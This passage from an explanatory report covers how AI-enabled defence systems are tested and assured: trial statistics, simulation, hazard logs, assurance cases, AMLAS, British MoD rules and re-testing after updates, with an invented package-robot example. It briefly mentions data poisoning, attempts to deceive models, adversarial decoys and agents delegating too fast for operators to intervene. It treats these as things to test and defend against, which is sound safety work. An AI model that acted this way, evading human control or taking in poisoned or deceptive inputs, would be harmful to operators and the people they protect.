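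The manual also ties the amount of testing to risk. Every test strategy must draw on a mission-based risk assessment and include a plan for evaluating safety concerns in critical AI functions. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These questions are close to the trust questions in the previous section, so a programme can use one trial to answer both. Live-fire testing must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model.

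The manual requires metrics and criteria but gives no pass thresholds or sample sizes. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A programme that buys a language-model agent therefore can't take its operational test procedures from this manual.

### Nagy's fourteen tasks and the contract

Work on the Navy's package robots also led to a list of 14 tasks for developers of learned functions, intended to provide the rigor that code review cannot. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) assigns the tasks to five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding, and test and evaluation.

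| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| 1. Score whether the function is an "AI Type" | Requirements |
| 2. Justify machine learning over conventional code | Requirements |
| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | Requirements |
| 4. Answer questions about development, such as whether the data fit the mission | Requirements, architecture, test |
| 5. Rank the attributes that matter most for recognising each class | Requirements, architecture, coding |
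| 6. Group those attributes by importance and by the availability of their sources | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 7. Answer questions about how the data set came about | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 8. Set aside random test data before any developer uses them | Requirements, test |
| 9. Tabulate missing and sparse data, with expected and actual results | Requirements, design, test |
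| 10. Make a confusion matrix, which counts each kind of error | Design, test |
| 11. Measure performance across all alarm thresholds | Design, coding, test |
| 12. Balance overfitting against underfitting | Design |
| 13. Carry out a subsystem hazard analysis | Design, coding, test |
| 14. Answer questions about how the algorithm was developed | Design, coding, test |

The first task, identifying the AI, can be difficult because programmes do not always declare it. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did.

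The matrix in Task 10 would answer the earlier question of how often an algorithm mistakes hospitals for missile launchers, because it counts those errors separately. Task 11 lets testers choose between two curves, and for rare targets they should choose the one that plots the share of alarms that are correct. That curve would show that nearly all of the periscope detector's alarms are false, whereas the other, which plots detections against false alarms, would make the detector look excellent.

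The number of tasks depends on how much confidence the programme needs. Level 1 applies every task at every stage. Level 2 omits the coding stage, level 3 also omits design, level 4 keeps only requirements and testing, and level 5 consists of the first four tasks at the requirements stage. This closely follows MIL-STD-882E, which requires less as the criticality index rises. The robots' recognition function, with an index of 1, would get all 14 tasks. At the coding stage, its developers would examine the data, the error rates and the hazards. The task list does not specify the size of the tests, which the programme decides.

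A contractor will normally do this work only if the contract requires it. US defence contracts contain a Contract Data Requirements List, which names the documents and data the contractor must deliver. In an accompanying paper, Nagy proposes adding an AI Development Plan to that list, because existing software development plans have no common structure. The plan covers the first nine tasks and consists of five documents: a justification report, a best-practices report, a measurement report, a test-readiness report, and tables of missing and sparse data. For the recognition network, the tables could show how many training images lack an infrared channel and what success rate the developers expect without it. Testers would then switch off the infrared channel and compare the actual success rate with the expected one.

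The hazard analysis is task 13, which is outside the plan, so the programme has to order it separately. The paper also does not treat adversarial attacks as a system safety issue, although it calls for an analysis if they become a concern. A programme that followed the paper strictly could omit from its safety tests an attack such as the painted launcher roof that lures a patrol into range.

Access to data is another problem. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and wording on "software" may not cover the trained model. Contractors may also regard their synthetic data as valuable property. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of access, so that testers can estimate how much testing each level would save and the programme can compare that saving with the price.

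### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. The last column below is based on one robot making a delivery every ten minutes, day and night.

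| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 57 years |

On the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, a probability below 1 in 1,000 is Remote and one below 1 in a million is Improbable. The amount of testing needed depends on what the programme applies the probability to. If a robot makes 500 deliveries in its life and the scale refers to a lifetime, Remote means fewer than about one wrong delivery in 500,000, and showing that takes 1.5 million trials without a wrong delivery.

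A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, twice as good as a requirement of 1 in 1,000, the system has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a system ten times better than required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 trials, and the system that is twice as good as required has a 31 per cent chance of passing. Managers should know these odds before the test, because after an unlucky failure there will be pressure to explain it away and start counting again.

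Independence is the assumption that testers break most often. Successive images of the same person tend to share errors. If 3,000 images come from 30 separate approaches, a cautious tester would therefore use n = 30, which gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent.

Programmes can reduce the number of trials by testing each link of a chain separately. Suppose that the recogniser picks the wrong person in 20 of 1,000 deliveries, operators accept five of 100 wrong people, and the lock never opens wrongly in 3,000 attempts. The upper bounds on these failure rates are about 2.9 per cent, 10.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about three wrong deliveries in a million. This takes 4,100 trials, whereas testing the whole chain directly would take about a million. But the chance that at least one of the three bounds is too low could be as high as 15 per cent. The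 multiplication is also valid only if, as with the robots' second network, testers measured each safeguard on the cases that got past the one before.

### Simulation, targeted search and stratified tests

A simulator could run three million deliveries in a weekend. With no failures, the bound of one in a million would apply to the simulated robot. For the real one,

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation shows none).

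To estimate the last term, testers can repeat some deliveries both live and in simulation. If only the real robot fails in none of 300 pairs, the term could still be as high as 1 per cent. On statistics alone, then, testers can claim no more with the simulator than they could from the 300 live trials. Engineers who want to claim more must explain why the differences between the simulation and the real robot are harmless, for example because the simulated part is well-understood physics such as braking distance.

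That explanation is hard to give for images. Learned components can respond to details in the data that people and conventional software ignore, so simulations accepted for conventional systems will probably need fresh validation, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. The guidebook calls for checking whether a simulation reproduces realistic sensor inputs, hardware timing, and the randomness of the real environment.

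Simulators are better at finding failures than at ruling them out. In a targeted search, a program uses the result of each test to choose the next, moving towards conditions in which the component does worse. Suppose a search finds that low sun on a wet lens makes the robot choose the wrong person, and live trials confirm this in 40 of 200 attempts. If weather records show that these conditions occur in one delivery in 5,000, they contribute

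(40 / 200) × (1 / 5,000) = 4 × 10⁻⁵

wrong matches per delivery. Three thousand random deliveries would have had only an 11 per cent chance of revealing even one such error. The calculation depends on the weather records, and it covers only the failure that the search found. A search that finds nothing provides no upper bound, since it may have looked in the wrong place.

Stratified testing divides the trials among conditions that experts have chosen in advance. If 90 per cent of deliveries take place in clear weather, 9 per cent in haze and 1 per cent in snow, a representative sample of 900 contains only nine in snow. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 28 per cent. Running 300 trials in each condition, again with no failures, lowers that bound to 1 per cent and raises the bound for clear weather only from 0.4 to 1 per cent. To get an overall rate, testers multiply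 the rate in each condition by its share of deliveries and add the results. They need to know those shares, and each condition must be reasonably uniform. For example, the failure rate in snow might be much higher for people in white coats, which a single figure for snow would not show. The guidebook supports testing rare conditions more often than they occur in use, noting that representative data may even be counterproductive when a mission depends on rare events.

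Ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different factors at least once. This method, called combinatorial testing, assumes that one or two factors are enough to trigger a failure, and one test per pair may not reveal an error that occurs only some of the time. The same idea helps to find combinations missing from training data. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists a Coverage of Data Explorer among projects for the Pentagon's operational-test office.

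All these methods need somebody to know the right answer for each test, and sometimes nobody does. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how the output changes when the input does. For example, if a tester replaces a word in a report with a synonym, the software's summary of the report should keep the same meaning. The method can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because a system that is consistently wrong will pass.

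### Where fixed test cases stop being enough

Everything so far depends on a tester being able to set up a situation, run the system and compare the result with a standard. To find out how far this works for agents, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice. They found eight, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table are adapted from their scenarios.

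| What testers assume | How an agent in a headquarters could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can specify the behaviour, the inputs and the connected systems in advance | An agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships decides for itself which radars and reports to consult, and somebody connects a new source after the test |
| Results repeat, stay current and relate to a fixed objective | An agent that remembers last week's planning gives different advice today, or shifts its priorities as the campaign changes |
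| Parts that pass their tests will work together | One subagent plans a strike and another plans fuel deliveries. Each plan is sound, but both need the same road |
| A person can control the system | Agents delegate work so quickly that the operator has no time to step in |

Repeating a test solves part of the problem. If an agent gives unsafe advice in 10 per cent of runs from the same starting point, a test with one run will miss it nine times out of ten. Testers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But testers learn little from 29 runs with an empty memory about an agent that has been in use for a month. They could save copies of the agent's memory at different points in its use and start some runs from each, though they would still have to guess what future users will put into it.

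The final answer may also be a poor measure, because an agent could correctly report that a bridge is clear after reading a report about a different bridge. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend judging the whole trajectory, meaning the sources, tools and intermediate steps. They think that broad claims such as "the agent is safe for command and control" lack support, but that narrower ones are possible once the methods mature. For example, a programme might claim that the agent works only within a stated mission, that ordinary code prevents it from sending an order without approval, and that its advice varies between runs by no more than a measured amount. The claim about sending orders is the easiest to test, because engineers can review the code and try to bypass it.

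The argument is mostly inference. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments on agents and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also leave human supervision for later research, partly because operators can't calibrate their reliance on a system whose performance keeps changing. That omission matters for safety because hazard logs often depend on a human check as the mitigation.

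Porter and colleagues suggest a gradual approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, which they compare to the training of hospital doctors. The system first performs its least risky task under supervision, while recording what it would have done with greater powers. Testers compare those records with what happened and extend its powers as the evidence grows. An agent could begin by summarising reports while drafting recommendations that nobody acts on. This would reveal bad recommendations, but not the errors that arise once people follow the advice, the enemy responds, and the agent has to deal with a situation it helped create.

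## How is the combined assessment assembled and approved?

By the end of testing, a programme has a hazard log, a trust record and test reports, often written by people who rarely meet. Whoever accepts the risk has to see how these fit together. Programmes commonly present them as a linked table or an assurance case. Each row of the table follows a hazard from its cause to the remaining risk and the person who owns it. An assurance case presents the evidence as an argument for a claim about the system. Gaps are easier to spot in a table because they leave empty cells, but an assurance case is better for explaining why several results together are good enough.

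### One hazard from rating to result

This entry is about the Navy's package robots, with its fields listed down the page instead of across it. All the numbers are invented, and the probabilities cover a robot's working life of 500 deliveries.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot offers its hazardous package to someone other than the recipient |
| Cause | The recogniser, which learned largely from synthetic pictures, matches a lookalike |
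| Initial rating | Catastrophic. The recogniser picks the wrong person in 2 per cent of deliveries, so without safeguards a wrong delivery is almost certain during the robot's life (1A, High) |
| Mitigations | An operator compares live video with a photograph before approving the handover. A lock stays shut unless the recipient's radio tag responds |
| Tests and results | Recogniser: 20 wrong matches in 1,000 deliveries. Operators in their first week: accepted 5 of 100 wrong people. Lock: no wrong openings in 6,000 attempts |
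| Trust finding | After six weeks of routine deliveries, operators accepted 40 of 100 wrong people |
| Residual risk | Serious (1D) with the first-week result, High (1C) with the six-week result |
| Owner | The programme manager, until an official with authority over that risk level signs |

In both operator trials, testers used people whom the recogniser had already mistaken for the recipient. The residual risk is the product of the three 95 per cent upper bounds and the number of deliveries. With first-week operators, this gives

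0.029 × 0.102 × 0.0005 × 500 = 7.4 × 10⁻⁴,

which is Remote. The entry should also note the chance, up to 15 per cent, that at least one bound is too low.

### When the safety and trust findings disagree

With the six-week result, the upper bound for the operators rises from 10.2 to 49 per cent, and the probability of a wrong delivery rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻³. That probability is classed as Occasional, which makes the risk High. The six-week figure belongs in the calculation because most deliveries will take place after the first week, and averaging it with the earlier figure would hide the decline. A safety engineer might defend the lower rating because the operators had followed the procedure and the check had passed its test. Both results can be correct, since they describe the same check at different points in the operators' service.

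The trust finding also weakens the argument for software control category 3, which requires redundant, independent protection. Reviewers might decide that a check that lets through two wrong people in five no longer counts as such protection. The recogniser would then return to category 2, and its developers would again have to complete the code analysis that index 1 requires.

The programme could submit the hazard as a High risk or improve the check. Suppose it adds a password, changed daily, that the recipient must say before the operator can approve. After another six weeks of routine work, operators accept 6 of 100 wrong people. The upper bound is now 11.5 per cent, and the probability over a robot's life is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the risk is Serious again. But the password adds a few seconds to each delivery, so the team must reopen the hazard entry for the second robot arriving too late.

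The accepting authority might then be asked whether to accept a Serious risk of wrong delivery for this version of the recogniser, in daylight, for up to 500 deliveries per robot, with the password in use. The request should include the 40 wrong acceptances as well as the later 6, because they show that safety depends on the password, which a busy unit may be tempted to skip.

Findings can also disagree in the other direction. If operators rejected 30 per cent of genuine recipients, the risk of a wrong delivery might look very low while many packages never arrived. Soldiers might then carry the packages themselves, which would expose them to other dangers, or find a way to keep the lock open, which would invalidate its test result.

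### Who may accept the risk

MIL-STD-882E refers to DoD Instruction 5000.02 for who may accept each level of risk, according to ANSI's summary, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Under the 2015 edition of that instruction, the component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military service, accepted High risks. An official at the level of a program executive officer accepted Serious risks, and the programme manager accepted Medium and Low risks. Because the November 2025 reform changed whom programme managers report to, a programme should confirm who may now accept Serious risks.

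In the robot example, the trust finding would therefore have sent the decision to a more senior official. A manager with a deadline has a reason to prefer the first-week result, so someone outside the programme should check which figure went into the calculation.

Army practice provides some of this separation. *Safety Verification*, an Army web page archived in 2013, describes two documents. In a safety assessment report, the developer summarises the hazards, assesses the risks and recommends ways to reduce them. In a Safety Confirmation, the test agency gives its own findings and states whether the system meets its safety requirements. An official who receives both can compare the developer's account with the testers'.

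### How the Army combines risk from design and use

Before soldiers receive new equipment, the Army puts it through a process called materiel release. According to Mutuel, this process requires three certifications: that the equipment is safe when soldiers use it as intended and in the intended environment, that it meets its performance requirements, and that the Army can supply and maintain it. The Army may release equipment for demonstrations and tests, training or operations.

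The safety certification covers risks from design, installation, operation, maintenance and the environment. The Army has traditionally assessed the risk in the equipment separately from the risk in how units use it, and has accepted each through its own process. The safety office of its Aviation and Missile Command expects the two risks to merge into a composite risk, partly because a learned function's performance depends heavily on where and how people use it.

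The robot example shows why the separation can mislead. If a commander plans 1,000 deliveries per robot instead of 500, the equipment is unchanged, but the probability of a wrong delivery over a robot's life doubles from 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.7 × 10⁻³, which raises the risk from Serious to High. An acquisition official who considers only the equipment and a commander who sees only a certified robot may both miss this increase. A composite assessment would make the number of deliveries part of the hazard entry, so changing it would require a new decision.

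Mutuel notes that hazard analyses have to change before the Army can work this way, because risks from doctrine, training and equipment are still assessed separately. Accepting the combined risk may also get harder. Acquisition officials do not usually command the units that use the equipment, and commanders cannot redesign it, so each would depend on the other to keep the risk within the limit.

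### What an assurance case adds to the table

The calculation for the robots depends on testers having measured each safeguard on the people who would get past the previous one. The table barely shows this assumption, but in an assurance case the team has to state and defend it.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed templates for such arguments with funding from Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. The templates use a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence. For the robots, part of a case might run as follows:

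- **Claim:** a robot has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong delivery during its life.
- **Argument:** a wrong delivery happens only if the recogniser, the operator and the lock all fail.
- **Side claim:** the tests measured each safeguard on the cases it will actually face.
- **Evidence:** the three sets of trial results.

The side claim justifies the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating or proving it, and supporting it directly with evidence. Restricting arguments to these steps makes an unjustified inference harder to hide.

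They also build doubts into the case as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that an enemy has stolen several recipients' tags. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as finding that every operator in the trial was in their first week. Bloomfield and colleagues say it is a research problem to calculate how much each doubt should lower confidence, and they expect many teams to judge the effect in words rather than numbers.

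Kroll and Berzins still described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc in 2022, so published templates did not immediately lead to a common practice.

### The American claims-based framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for the whole Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of them worked in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

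The paper defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Every assurance case takes its top-level claim from this definition. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it. The paper's definition of harm is wider than the one in MIL-STD-882E and includes harm to society and to mission outcomes. If the delivery robots failed to get packages to genuine recipients, that would therefore count as harm, and an assessment of only the risk of wrong delivery would miss it.

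The process has three phases, and teams may repeat steps within or between them.

| Phase | Main steps | Example for the package robots |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Start an assurance plan, describe the need and the system, identify issues specific to AI, define claims, decide what evidence will count and how to review it, and plan for upkeep | Agree before any trial that operators must have six weeks' experience |
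| Establish | Plan and carry out assessments, analyse the results, make improvements and verify them, then obtain review and acceptance of the case | Add the password, repeat the operator trial and submit the case |
| Maintain | Monitor the system, collect feedback, manage changes and incidents, and reassess | Check in service how often operators approve without the password |

Agreeing on the evidence in advance is probably the framework's best protection against people choosing the results that suit them. If the plan requires experienced operators, a manager cannot decide after the trial to rely on the first-week result.

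Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can each approve a system while missing a problem that none of them covers. For example, a security team may test a robot's network connections without examining manipulated images, while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. An altered image could still make the robot move dangerously. A single case would bring the two reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues also want to save time by reusing evidence, which might spare developers from repeating a test for several offices.

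The framework has no scale linking risk to effort. Teams tailor their work to the system's purpose, environment and possible impact, and choose their own assessment methods, acceptance criteria and roles. This makes the framework easy to fit to existing programmes, but two teams with similar robots could do very different amounts of work and both follow it. For safety-significant software, a programme could use the index and level of rigor from MIL-STD-882E as the scale. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that teams need more detail on the steps, and on how they fit with existing policy, to use the framework in practice.

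### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a narrower subject in more detail. It sets out six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The examples are invented.

| Stage | What the team argues | Example for the recogniser |
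|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | These system safety requirements apply to the component | It must direct the robot only to the recipient |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements capture what the system needs | At most 3 wrong matches in 100 deliveries in daylight |
| 3. Data | The data are suitable for those requirements | Pictures include lookalikes and wet lenses |
| 4. Learning | The team built and tested the model appropriately | Developers justify their choice of network |
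| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers have not seen | Testers run 1,000 deliveries with new people |
| 6. Deployment | The complete system remains safe, even when the model makes predictable errors | The operator and lock stop wrong matches |

The second stage links the hazard analysis to numbers that developers can use. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians, in their correct positions, when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Safety engineers can then question whether 10 per cent is the right limit, and testers can measure whether the model stays within it.

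At the verification stage, every requirement needs at least one test or proof, and the team must log how it kept the verification data from the developers. More critical models should have more independent verification, which may mean using a separate team or organisation. Before deployment, the team predicts the model's errors and shows that the system can detect them and respond safely.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a learned component for a car's pedestrian emergency brake and reports 34 resulting pieces of safety evidence. Producing them takes a lot of work for one component, but each has a stated purpose in the argument.

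AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained on labelled data and then frozen. It takes the system's safety requirements as an input and records their correctness as an assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to consider human oversight, including over-reliance on automation, when deciding what the component must achieve. But even with a flawless AMLAS case for the recogniser, operators could still approve 40 of 100 wrong people, so the wider safety case would have to include the trust finding.

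### Putting a number on the argument

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to connect a numerical target for the whole system to evidence about its learned classifier. They use HAZOP to find hazards and fault trees to divide the permitted risk among the system's parts. They then estimate the probability that the classifier will mislabel a random input from those it will receive in use. Two of the researchers work at Dstl, and the case studies include simulated underwater vehicles.

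The estimate combines the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs) with tests of how often small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. An error on a common view of a dock therefore counts for more than one on a view the vehicle will almost never have. Ordinary tests measure either accuracy without the robustness evidence or robustness without accounting for how common the inputs are.

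The operational profile is the weak point, because nobody knows exactly what a vehicle will encounter on a future mission. The method also assumes that sufficiently similar inputs have the same correct label, but a vehicle may need to respond differently to two nearly identical pictures if one shows an open dock and the other a blocked one.

Dong and colleagues suggest setting the tolerable level of risk by the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which the new system must perform at least as well overall as the people or equipment it replaces. This gives a programme a target where no standard sets one. However, a system can meet the target and still do worse in some conditions. The robots might make fewer wrong deliveries than human couriers in total but many more in snow.

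### What British defence rules require

British defence uses safety cases more than the American process described above does. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) links safety case reports, where they apply, to the points at which equipment needs approval to continue. The ministry's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2023) makes safety part of the assessment for investment decisions.

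The main rules for AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). Teams must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and pass new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification. They must test the AI throughout its operating envelope, including at the edges, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. To support the safety case, they must analyse how people and AI share the work in every mode. Training should help users calibrate their trust, including in unusual cases where they have to fall back on another way of working.

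JSP 936 adds an ethical risk rating based on the impact and likelihood of the risk that remains after mitigation. The highest ratings need approval from the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases from ministers. A Major rating needs approval at the level of the whole ministry, for example from its investment committee, while the organisation running the project can approve Moderate and Minor ratings. This rating is separate from the safety assessment, so a project could have a tolerable accident risk and still need a minister's approval because it is novel and contentious. *Supporting Resources*, from a research project with Dstl, says the toolkit for the rating is not available to the general public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how a team reached its rating.

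JSP 936 also covers "assurance risk", which comes from the difficulty of obtaining adequate evidence about AI. If this risk is too great for an application, the ministry must not adopt AI for it. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that has not completed the required software tasks can ask an official to accept the resulting risk. The British rule is stricter as written, but the cover note to JSP 936 describes the document as in many ways an ideal end state. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

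For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) calls for the safety case to include all the risks from AI and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. It lists AMLAS as available guidance and recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed in service. If a team cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable, it should gather evidence from trials and analysis and keep looking for counter-evidence in service. The authority warns that tests cannot replace careful development.

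British practice also requires risk to life to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Even with a Serious rating for the robots, the team would still have to explain why it had not added, say, a cheap second tag.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

People usually write an assurance case to get approval, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and neglect evidence against it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that unstated assumptions can create false confidence, and that confirmation bias can make an unsystematic search for doubts superficial. For example, after an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved in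 its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

A linked table can also be one-sided, because a team can leave out a trial with unfavourable results as easily as it can in a written argument. But the omission may be harder to notice in a persuasive narrative.

Recording doubts makes it harder to argue selectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dealt with every potential defeater. The team may refute a defeater, change the system or the argument in response, or accept it as a residual doubt that the decision-maker can see. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for recording defeaters, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. A card for the robots might look like this.

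| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | Operators stop comparing faces carefully once the work becomes routine |
| Who raised it? | Trust analysts, from trials with experienced operators |
| When did it arise? | Six weeks into the trial of the current model |
| Where does it apply? | At the operator's station, in every delivery |
| Why does it matter? | It raises the risk from Serious to High |
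| How did the team respond? | It added a daily password, which reduced wrong acceptances from 40 to 6 in 100. The remaining 6 are in the residual risk, and a change in staffing requires a new trial |

Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep rejected doubts and the replies to them, because a later reviewer may find a reply unconvincing. They have demonstrated the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested whether people who use them find more flaws. A team could also fill in many cards about minor doubts and miss a serious one. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. This would be more useful to a programme if the people who build it gain nothing from approval.

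Other people can check explicit assumptions without redoing the whole analysis. For example, if the robots' case includes the assumption that they work only in daylight, a reviewer can ask what prevents their use after dark.

Both measures still need a reviewer who is independent and knows enough to object. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with stakeholders about certification, finds that reviewers need considerable expertise in both safety and data science. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on a case, but objective acceptance criteria are hard to write. For a function that could kill someone, a programme could ask two reviewers to judge the case separately before discussing it. If they disagree, the accepting official should see both opinions.

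## What happens when the model, mission or threat changes?

The official who accepts a risk does so for one version of a system under stated conditions. If developers retrain the model or a commander sends the system somewhere new, the evidence behind that decision may no longer apply. An official has to accept any new or increased risk, but somebody first has to notice the change and work out what it affects.

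| Change | Example | Evidence in doubt | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers add desert photographs to the launcher detector's training data | Every measured error rate | The developers |
| New sensor | The drone gets a different camera | Tests with pictures from the old camera | The engineers who fit it |
| New theatre | The drone moves from woodland to desert | Results that depend on terrain, weather or civilian traffic | The planners |
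| Enemy countermeasure | Launchers carry a shell that makes them look like buses | The share of launchers the detector finds | Intelligence staff, or nobody until a launcher fires |
| Silent update | The company that hosts a language model replaces it overnight | Every test of the model's answers | Possibly nobody |

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so it can change without users installing anything. The contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The programme can also ask the model the same questions every day and check whether its answers shift more than they usually vary, though this may miss a change in how it answers other questions.

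Frequent updates make it harder to repeat tests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War calls for the department to be able to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. Getting permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. Testers can speed up some tests by running many copies of a model at once, but trials with people take longer. In the package-robot example, the operators' growing carelessness appeared only after six weeks of routine work. If a safety-critical function depends on a human check, a programme that updates the model every 30 days would always be relying on a trial of an older version.

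### Tracing a change through the records

The safety team uses the linked table described in the previous section to identify what to repeat. The team starts at the changed part and follows the links to the hazards that part can cause, the mitigations for those hazards and the tests that support each mitigation. It then decides which evidence is still valid, which needs a quick check and which is no longer valid.

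Suppose developers retrain the drone's detector on 4,000 real desert photographs because the desert pictures in its original training data were synthetic. The camera, display and operators' procedure stay the same.

| Recorded item | Does it survive? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards and diagram of who controls what | Yes, after a review | Ask soldiers who know the desert how far launchers drive and who else uses the tracks |
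| The display shows the age of each picture | Yes | Run a quick check with the new version |
| Radio delays stay under 60 seconds | Retraining has no effect on this, but the terrain may | Measure the delay in the desert |
| In 59 trials, operators never ordered fire on an old position | Only if their workload is similar | Repeat the trials if the new version sends cues much faster |
| 900 of 1,000 cues were correct | No, even in woodland | Fly new trials in every terrain where the new version will operate |
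| Operators accepted 20 per cent of wrong cues | No, because the new version's mistakes may look different | Repeat the trial with wrong cues from the new version |
| More than 17 wrong cues in 100 means withdrawal | No, because the limit depends on the old error rate | Recalculate it |

The old version is still approved for woodland, so the programme could keep both versions and have crews load whichever suits the terrain. This would avoid new woodland trials but create another hazard, because a crew might load the wrong one.

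The method finds only links that somebody recorded and kept current. Lance Sherry of George Mason University discussed this problem at a September 2025 workshop, according to the workshop report by the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university centre that works for the Pentagon. He said that safety analysts often develop hazard analyses and fault trees separately from the design, which leads to outdated assumptions. He proposed building the fault trees into the engineers' design model, so that a change in one would inform the other. This should help with a new camera, which appears in the design model, but not with an enemy's new decoy unless someone entered the decoy as a change.

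### Why a higher average is not enough

A retrained model may do better overall but worse on the cases that could kill someone. In this invented test, both versions of the detector run on the same 10,000 desert pictures.

| Pictures | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 launchers | 500 | 200 |
| 4,900 lorries and other vehicles | 490 | 245 |
| 100 buses | 5 | 30 |
| All 10,000 | 995 | 475 |

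Accuracy rises from 90.05 to 95.25 per cent, and the helicopter is safer because the detector misses fewer launchers. But the new version mistakes buses for launchers six times as often as the old one. If operators still accept 20 per cent of wrong cues, they will take six of every 100 photographed buses for launchers, compared with one before. They might accept more wrong cues if they have heard the new version is better.

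Testers should therefore set a separate limit for each hazard and require the new version to meet every limit. They also need enough pictures of the dangerous cases. With only ten buses in the test, the new version would have a 15 per cent chance of making no more than one mistake, so testers could miss the problem.

Comparing the two versions on the same pictures also shows which answers have changed. The new version might correct three of the old one's five errors on buses but get 28 other pictures wrong that the old one got right. The developers can investigate those 28 pictures, and the testers can use them in the next operator trial.

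Setting a separate limit for each group of pictures can also produce false alarms. If testers compare the versions on 20 groups, and each comparison independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that the new version is worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The test plan should state beforehand that testers will retest any failed group on fresh pictures, so that nobody can simply dismiss an unwelcome result as bad luck.

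### Monitoring in service

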